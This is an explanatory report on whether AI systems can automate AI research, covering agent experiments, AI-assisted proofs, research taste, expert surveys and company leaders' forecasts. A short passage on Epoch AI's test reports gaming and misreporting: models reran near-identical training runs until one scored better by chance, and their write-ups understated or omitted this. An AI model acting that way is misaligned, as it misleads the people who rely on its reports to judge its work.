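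The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They praised the agents' reading of the literature and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. They failed at deciding what to do when the first results were disappointing. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other discarded six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that what it had tried to build was impossible. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to infer this from the agent's failed attempts.

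The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewer rejected every draft, often for reasons the human experts later gave. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and disclosed this. But bias probably doesn't explain why the papers exceeded the page limit and failed the agents' own reviews. The team also repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. The sceptics' expectations were unreliable too, since nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

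A test by Epoch AI suggests that AI's success at research doesn't depend only on having a score to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and a measurable goal. Epoch compared the results with a recent method developed by people, which neither model had seen and in which a model learns from its own past mistakes.

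Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Epoch put Fable 5's share at 2%, which is effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups either understated this or omitted it.

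The comparison was demanding because Epoch chose a human method that had already worked, and most human research projects don't produce one. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, failed to match the human paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Models that were given the paper by Epoch failed too. A lack of original ideas can't explain these failures. The models also had trouble turning a known idea into a working method, so the common view that AI has mastered execution and lacks only taste is too simple.

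Epoch has also graded models on its own staff's work, from graphic design to planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models earned 65% of the available marks. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar faults in older models, although the rise in the top score suggests that overall performance is improving quickly.

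### Proofs of open problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can make original discoveries. As recently as November 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) described a model that often rediscovered known results and produced a few new ones. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, said AI had been good at working through a long tail of open problems and "knocking off the easiest".

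The proofs of autumn 2026 went far beyond that. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. People had settled one of them in three dimensions only the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

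These results rule out several ways of explaining away AI's success. Nobody had found these proofs before, so the models can't have memorised them. Experts had worked on the problems for decades, so they weren't still open because of neglect. Where a program has checked every step, as it did for local smoothing, a persuasive but faulty argument would not have passed. djbinder also found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results than of human ones, so AI was not just good at finding counterexamples.

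Philosophers still disagree about whether a model's output is original. Some treat it as a recombination of what the model learned in training. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that training on checkable answers works like natural selection, by producing variations and keeping the ones that succeed, and that the result is new knowledge. The singularity hypothesis depends more on whether this process works in AI research. If originality comes from trying many things and keeping what passes a check, it should be strongest where results are easy to check reliably.

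AI research often lacks such a check. A correct proof stays correct, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it can take weeks on expensive chips. People had also chosen the famous conjectures and stated them exactly before any AI tried to prove them. Proving a conjecture is a different achievement from deciding that it is worth decades of effort or inventing the concepts needed to state it. Even the proofs rely on earlier human work. When OpenAI published a proof in October about the theory behind the strong nuclear force, a committee of experts accepted it but said it did not properly credit the work it was based on.

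But a proof checker can confirm only that each step is correct, not that a half-finished argument will lead to a proof. To prove a hard theorem, a mathematician or a model has to choose promising intermediate results and give up on unpromising ones, which is much of what people mean by taste. The proofs are therefore evidence that AI can develop such judgement when it gets a clear answer at the end, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the answer is late, expensive or a matter of opinion.

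### Is taste just another skill?

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* argues that AI systems may be able to do original AI research without people. It points out that models once failed to explain jokes or work out what other people believe, and then learned to. It also argues that most AI progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes less research taste than the rare sudden insight.

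The essay's evidence is mixed. By May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of employees' most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded. When researchers had gone wrong, Mythos Preview often suggested a better next step than the one they chose. But according to a footnote, at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

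Testing many ideas might make up for weaker judgement. Wen and colleagues say it is debatable whether research needs taste or just a diversity of ideas, since an agent that can test hundreds of ideas may not need to guess which will work. This is plausible for small models, but when each test ties up thousands of chips, a company can't try everything, and guessing well becomes more valuable. In Anthropic's experiment, the diversity also came partly from people, who had to assign the agents different directions.

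The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, are more sceptical. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they expect AI to progress quickly on narrow, checkable goals such as efficiency, but they don't expect this to produce broad self-improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest why the gap might last. They split the choice of research direction into two problems, verifying whether a result is good and choosing what deserves evaluation. Better checks help with verification, but they don't show whether a system is pursuing the wrong goal.

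The dispute is partly about whether companies can train models to have good research judgment. Training requires a signal that separates good research decisions from bad ones, and AI reviewers might provide it. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues identified many of the flaws that experts found, which suggests that models can recognise bad research before they can produce good research. If so, developers could train agents to satisfy the reviewers. However, both papers they reviewed were bad, so reviewers that reject almost everything could have produced the same result. One outside AI reviewing tool also recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

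On present evidence, research taste seems to be improving more slowly than skills whose results are easy to check. The failures come from only one or two generations of models, too few to show a permanent barrier. But the successes all depended on people choosing a good problem and a way to score it, so they don't justify assuming that taste will soon catch up.

### Results that would favour each view

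Several of these experiments would become much more informative if researchers repeated them with new models:

| Test | If taste is one more skill | If taste is a lasting bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished research questions, with reviewers who don't know which papers AI wrote | Acceptance rates rise with each generation of models | The same failures persist while benchmark scores climb |
| Choosing the next step when the researcher chose well | The models' suggestions win about half the time | They stay near 20% |
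| Parallel agents without assigned directions | They explore varied ideas and do as well as directed agents | They keep settling on similar ideas |
| Ideas developed on small models | Agents can tell which will work on large models | People still have to choose which to scale up |
| AI reviewers judging a mixture of good and bad papers | They agree with experts, and training on their verdicts improves new research | They can't tell the papers apart, or agents learn to fool them |

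It is quite possible that agents will learn to choose the next experiment within a project while people still choose the projects. That would remove much of the human work from AI research, but by Amdahl's law the remaining human work would limit how much the research could speed up. How much it did so would depend on how often people had to choose a project.

Taste may also matter less than either side thinks. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving known measures. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, says in his newsletter Import AI that there is little evidence of AI producing paradigm-shifting insights, but he expects major changes even if it never does.

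Companies could help answer this by reporting where the improvements in each new model came from and whether a person or an AI proposed them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* offers a possible format. It divides a frontier company's work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. If the ratings for choosing research directions stayed low while models kept improving faster and faster, research taste would not be the bottleneck that sceptics expect.

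## How many researchers expect an intelligence explosion?

Nobody knows, because nobody has surveyed a large, representative group of AI researchers on whether and when they expect one. The research group AI Impacts has come closest, by asking conference authors whether a particular argument for an explosion is correct. Other surveys cover when AI will match people, whether today's methods can get it there, or how fast companies should go. These results limit what anyone can reasonably claim about how many researchers expect an explosion, but people often quote them as if they measured that number directly.

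### An argument that half of researchers took seriously

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group added four more publication venues and offered each participant $50. It received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%.

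Each person saw a random selection of the questions, and in 2023 only 299 answered the one about an intelligence explosion. They read an argument that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. The argument added that the resulting loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. AI Impacts then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

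| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

In 2022, 54% of respondents gave the argument an "about even" or better chance of being right, and this is the figure people usually quote. The share was 51% in 2016 and 53% in 2023. With 299 answers, chance alone could move a figure near 50% by almost six points in either direction, so these results show no real change. That is surprising, because ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved 13 years closer. Researchers apparently came to expect powerful AI sooner without changing their views on whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

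The 54% includes everyone who chose "about even", some of whom may have thought the argument slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so it does not show that most researchers expected an explosion. In 2023, only 29% called the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, while 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The argument also depends on AI doing nearly all research and development. A researcher could be certain that the argument is correct and still think this will not happen for a hundred years. And the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, which is easier to accept than a claim that it will.

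The question may make the belief look rarer than it is, because the argument is about technology as a whole, including drugs, batteries and aircraft. Someone who expects AI research to advance rapidly while clinical trials and factories slow everything else should answer "unlikely", despite expecting an intelligence explosion.

AI Impacts also asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point. The median answers were the same in 2022 and 2023:

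| Event | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore expected a transformation, but one that would probably take longer than two years to begin. In terms of the six claims in the first section, this is closer to radical change without an explosion. It is also far from a forecast that an explosion is near. The 2023 respondents together gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Multiplying that by the 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of its arrival gives roughly a 10% chance of both. The answers come from different people, and medians don't strictly multiply, but the 10% would have to be far too low to support the popular reading of the 54%.

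These follow-up questions also have a weakness, because they measure from the point when machines can do every task, including laying bricks and caring for patients. Many believers expect AI to take over AI research years before that, so in their view the speed-up would already have happened. They might reasonably give a low figure for the two years afterwards.

### When experts expect AGI

More recent surveys have focused on human-level AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report in 2025 that included a survey of 475 respondents, 76% of whom thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

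Sceptics often cite this result, which shows that most respondents doubted the simplest route to AGI. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea might also think that AI systems will help to find it, which is roughly what believers in recursive self-improvement (RSI) expect. Respondents' answers also depend on what they count as scaling up a current approach. Reasoning models, for example, came from a change in training as well as from more computing power, and respondents could disagree about whether that was a new approach.

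The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month it surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and policy researchers, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of predicting events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's purpose is to record what these groups believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. Because LEAP surveys many of the same people repeatedly, a change in its results is more likely to reflect a change of mind than if it used a new sample each time.

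*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, an AI system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

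All these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. News reports saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstate the panel's confidence.

A person who expects AGI in 2050 probably doesn't expect a full intelligence explosion in 2028, since an explosion would likely produce AGI soon afterwards. But someone could expect both, because the definition of AGI covers every desk job from law to architecture, and AI research might be automated long before the rest. A company might also keep such a system for its own use, and the definition only counts systems that are on sale.

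Panellists in the same wave also rated AI's likely impact by 2040, a question closer to what the singularity is supposed to mean for the world. They used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which places credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The superforecasters' figures were nearly the same.

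If a singularity belongs at level 10, the experts thought one by 2040 was unlikely but well worth planning for. That 11% doesn't measure belief in an intelligence explosion, because steady progress might also reach level 10 and a small explosion might not. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level had risen slightly since the previous summer, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

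### Asking about the acceleration itself

Two projects have asked about the mechanism more directly. In one, a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters about a future acceleration of AI progress, particularly a threefold one. The participants also predicted how society would change under several hypothetical conditions.

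With eighteen participants, one or two people can move a median a long way, so the study can't show how common any view is. METR ran it partly to find out where experts disagree most and how they would interpret new test results. The study's main advantage over the AI Impacts question is that researchers could check whether the pace had tripled, much as METR later estimated the pace at Anthropic. But the pace could triple once and stay there, so a forecaster who is sure it will triple may still reject the singularity hypothesis.

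LEAP's fourth wave, designed around the idea of an intelligence explosion, asked about its possible consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* lists questions about AI research, the value and hiring of technology companies, and the building of very large data centres. The institute can score the forecasts because these questions will later have clear answers. But many of these numbers could also rise for ordinary commercial reasons. A company's value might double because its products sell well, even if investors don't expect an explosion.

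### Wanting to slow down

Other surveys measure researchers' preferences, which readers can easily mistake for predictions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

That would be a striking change from 2023, when AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Tech Brew (2025) described a survey from that year in which about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible. The three questions were worded differently and went to different people, so the figures can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that support for going slower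 has grown.

Support for slowing AI development doesn't show whether a researcher expects an intelligence explosion. A researcher who puts the chance of an explosion at 5% might want to slow down because the consequences would be so bad. Another who doesn't believe in an explosion might want to slow down because of job losses, surveillance or faked videos. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the most common worry was the spread of false information, which 86% of respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern.

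A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential risk did not appear to be the main worry for most of them, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*. People tend to answer an open question with whatever is most on their minds, so they can take a risk seriously without mentioning it. In the survey that Tech Brew described, 51% of researchers said AGI was inevitable, but they were not asked when they expected it.

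The strongest sign of belief in an intelligence explosion inside frontier AI companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that 1,386 of their employees signed in July 2026. It asks the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It calls an acceleration beyond human understanding or control "a real risk", but says the size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

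Someone who thinks an explosion has a one-in-ten chance could honestly sign that, and the signatories' comments show a range of expectations. One signatory refers to "the coming intelligence explosion", while another starts from the possibility that AI will be as transformational as electricity, which is far short of a singularity. The petition is good evidence that more than a thousand people in the industry take the possibility of an explosion seriously. It can't show what share of the industry they make up, because it doesn't distinguish employees who disagreed from those who were too busy or feared for their jobs.

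### What company leaders predict

Leaders of AI companies speak more confidently than the panels, but some of their best-known remarks are not forecasts. Altman, for example, was describing the present in his July remark about the singularity.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that we are in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as the period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. He offered an AI system's proof of an open conjecture as an early example. A steady flow of discoveries would meet his definition if it was too fast for people to follow, even if AI systems never improved themselves.

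Clark also sees a 60% or higher chance that AI research will be possible with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Anyone can check this forecast when the date arrives, at least if the companies are open about how they divide research between people and AI.

| Speaker | Statement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), July 2026 | We are in the singularity | Description |
| Sam Altman, December 2026 | We are on the eve of the singularity | Forecast without a date |
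| Jack Clark (Anthropic) | We are in the early stages of the singularity | Description |
| Jack Clark | 60% or more for AI research without people by the end of 2028 | Forecast with a date and a probability |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2026 | About a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade | Forecast with a date and a probability |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Forecast with a date |
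| Elon Musk (xAI), late 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and certainly smarter than all people together by 2030 | Forecast with dates |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts Amodei's and Musk's statements with a study of expert opinion. The first of Musk's dates has passed, and he was wrong on any ordinary reading, since even the models of November 2026 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Amodei's forecast runs to the end of 2027.

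Most of these forecasts are about how capable AI will be, not how it will get there. Of the dated ones, only Clark's is about AI research itself. He predicts that it will no longer need people, but not that progress will then accelerate without limit. Hassabis gave his 50% estimate in a discussion at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he also said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it. OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a target rather than a forecast, and companies set targets partly to motivate people.

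### Who answers, and how the question is put

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If people who worry or get excited about advanced AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it, the results will exaggerate how common their views are. To check for this, AI Impacts looked up demographic details of the people it had invited and found that most demographic groups had responded at similar rates, according to its *FAQ*. One exception was researchers with more than a thousand citations, who were only 69% as likely to take part. Those who did respond were about as likely as other respondents to see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so their lower response rate probably did little to skew the answers to that question.

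These checks are better than those in most surveys, but they can't rule out that researchers' opinions affected whether they replied. Two researchers of the same age, country and seniority can disagree about an intelligence explosion, and only one of them may care enough to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part and objected to how the questions were framed, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others stayed away for the same reason, the survey missed the people most likely to disagree with its premises.

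Selection is a bigger problem in smaller polls. One commenter on the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain set of ideas, given them memos to read by central proponents of those ideas, and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. Such a poll can still help show what an influential circle believes, but not what AI researchers in general believe.

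Small changes in wording can shift researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second only by 2116. This 69-year gap is larger than most of the disagreements that people use these surveys to settle.

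Risk questions show a similar effect. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something equally bad. A separate group, asked about the chance of this happening because people could not control the AI, gave a median of 10%. The more specific event can't be more likely than the general one. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be chance, or that people find a detailed story more believable. The 2023 survey produced the same two medians, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

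The argument for an intelligence explosion is itself a detailed story. Respondents read the reasoning in its favour, but no argument against it, before judging whether it was correct. A version that also mentioned the limited supply of chips, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, might well have produced lower estimates. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would be easy to do.

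When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it misreported one of the panel's forecasts. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks, outperform any software engineer and develop cures for cancer on its own. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* checked the report and found that the panellists had answered a different question. They had predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The institute later corrected its description.

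The two readings can give very different numbers. A forecaster who is sure that AI in 2030 will be impressive but fall well short of the rapid scenario might still expect 23% of her colleagues to pick "rapid" as the nearest match, because people judge such things differently. She would then answer 23% even though she thinks the scenario has close to zero probability of coming true. The AGI question in the 2026 wave also depends on what the panel will agree on, so it partly measures how experts expect other experts to behave.

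### Have the forecasters been right?

If experts have consistently underestimated AI progress, as their recent record suggests, the panels' dates are probably too late. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies came closest, with a slight overestimate.

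Some of these forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who is more optimistic about AI's progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

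LEAP's 2026 wave contains a similar case. Panellists forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the wave opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year. This overstates the pace of progress, because Anthropic had finished the model before METR published its score, but the forecasters had evidently not expected a model like it so soon.

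The median expert also predicted an eight-hour horizon at the 80% level in 2030, while superforecasters predicted 2028. Going from about three hours to eight takes a little under one and a half doublings. At the doubling time that the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated in April, that would take about half a year. The experts' date is therefore right only if progress slows, which they may have had good reasons to expect.

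By contrast, forecasters in a survey that the AI Digest ran at the start of 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, far earlier than LEAP's dates, probably because of who chose to take part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the survey helps to track a view like that of *AI 2027*, in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities.

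Being right about benchmarks does not show that someone is also right about 2030, and company leaders do not deserve the most trust just because their forecasts came closest. Forecasting next year's scores well requires little more than extending a trend, whereas forecasting an intelligence explosion means predicting that the trend will bend sharply upwards. Someone can be excellent at the first without having any special insight into the second. The leaders' record is also mixed, since the group includes Musk, whose first predicted date was badly wrong.

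The record does justify moving the panels' dates earlier. If experts repeatedly underestimate AI progress over a year or two, their forecast of AGI around 2050 probably contains some of the same error. The size of the correction is much harder to estimate, because revenue and benchmark scores measure the kinds of progress that have gone best. If the remaining obstacles are research taste or slow experiments, forecasters who were too cautious about mathematics could still be right, or even too optimistic, about everything else.

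### How common is the belief?

Many AI researchers seem to believe that an intelligence explosion is possible. In 2023, only 23% of those who read the argument for one put its chance of being broadly correct at 20% or less. Far fewer are confident in it, as 29% thought the argument was clearly more likely to be right than wrong, and their agreement was conditional.

A minority of researchers in the wider field probably believe that an explosion is near, but this is inferred from predicted dates for AGI, and no one has measured it. The belief is almost certainly more common at frontier companies, judging by the petition and by what their leaders say. Interviews with 25 researchers have explored how opinion differs between companies and universities, but no one has polled a random sample of company staff.

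A better survey would ask separately about the steps that people now treat as one. When will AI do nearly all AI research? How much faster will AI progress be in the year after that, if the supply of chips grows at its usual rate? Will the pace keep rising in later years or level off? Researchers could answer each question with a number, and the survey could ask company employees and academics the same questions.

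Such a survey would also need to be new. The 299 answers date from October 2023, when AI could not yet carry out a research project of any length. LEAP's AGI forecasts date from the spring of 2026, before that autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project and Tadepalli drew very different conclusions from that report, and nobody has yet asked a large group of researchers which of the two they agree with.

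## Why do company researchers and academics disagree?

Researchers at frontier companies seem more likely than academics to expect an intelligence explosion. They may know something that outsiders don't, or their workplaces may attract and encourage believers. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 to look for the reasons (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

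### Who took part

The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics (including five PhD students), three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at non-profits. The team found 15 participants through relevant papers and conference workshops, and the other ten through personal contacts and participants' recommendations.

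The sample is small and not random, and it leans towards people already interested in the subject. Field alone developed the categories for participants' answers, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts that compare groups, the team had Claude read each transcript and classify the person's position.

David Krueger, who supervised the study, also campaigns to stop AI development. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he argued that American voters want a pause on AI itself. The interviewer named Krueger to every participant at the start, which might have influenced some answers, although the team deliberately included people with contrary views. The interviews help explain why researchers hold their views, but they can't show how common those views are.

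### What they agreed on and where they parted

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But participants could worry about automation without expecting explosive growth. The interviewer defined automation broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that society would adapt too slowly. A lasting threefold speed-up in AI development could be enough to cause both problems. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

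Most participants expected AI to master programming first and then gradually take over research. Company researchers mostly thought ordinary improvements would be enough to get there. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. A Stanford PhD student, for example, doubted that current language models could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance.

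Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher expected gradual change and criticised the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out. They often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI, but disagreed about how hard it would be.

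Some of the disagreement is about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies count any AI feedback on model improvement, while others require full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that one kind of RSI had been going on for years, because people already use each generation of models to write code for the next. A company researcher who says that RSI has begun and an academic who says it hasn't may therefore be describing the same facts.

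### Secret models and red lines

The study gives two figures for how many participants expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for internal use. In the main text, only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep them internal. Another 20% expected public release, and the rest said it would depend. The abstract's figure may also include people who expected companies to sell a weaker version and keep the best one. The lower figure is safer to quote because the study explains how it classified the answers.

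| Reason to keep the models internal | Interviews | Reason to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Company culture or business model | 6 |
| | | Value to customers in other fields | 4 |
| | | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

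A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of chip time might do AI research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would lose money by selling that time to the public at the ordinary price.

Participants also disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. They raised three difficulties:

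- The more precisely a rule defines the limit, the less closely it matches the danger.
- Governments would struggle to check whether companies were obeying it.
- A limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late would be useless.

Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, according to the abstract, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits.

### Seeing progress from the inside

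Company researchers often use new models months before the public does. A former company researcher said that people at these companies remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, and the objections from each period that turned out to be false.

This experience makes their views more reliable on what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that much of the data needed to judge the question exists only inside the companies. But nobody at a company has yet seen what happens after AI takes over all of the research, so insiders have to rely on models and analogies, as everyone else does, to predict whether progress would then keep accelerating.

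First-hand impressions can also mislead. The developers in METR's early trial, for example, wrongly thought AI had made them faster. Better information hasn't always produced better forecasts, either. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, even though she kept updating her predictions. This suggests that she had been underestimating progress despite being an insider.

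Companies have published more since the interviews. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Academics can't check such figures or see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, as Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Company researchers who have seen that evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions from academics who haven't.

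### Who joins the companies

Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. If, for example, a fifth of new AI PhDs expected an intelligence explosion, and they were three times as likely as the others to join a frontier company, about 43% of the company's recruits would be believers before they had seen an unreleased model.

Selection makes widespread agreement at a company weaker evidence for the belief, though it doesn't make the belief wrong. Doubt at universities is likewise weaker evidence against it if believers keep leaving. Data on how often people change their minds after joining or leaving a company would be more informative. The four former company researchers had mixed views on how clear the path was, but four people are too few to show whether doubts usually begin before or after researchers leave.

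Some people also leave AI companies because they believe the technology could be catastrophic. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

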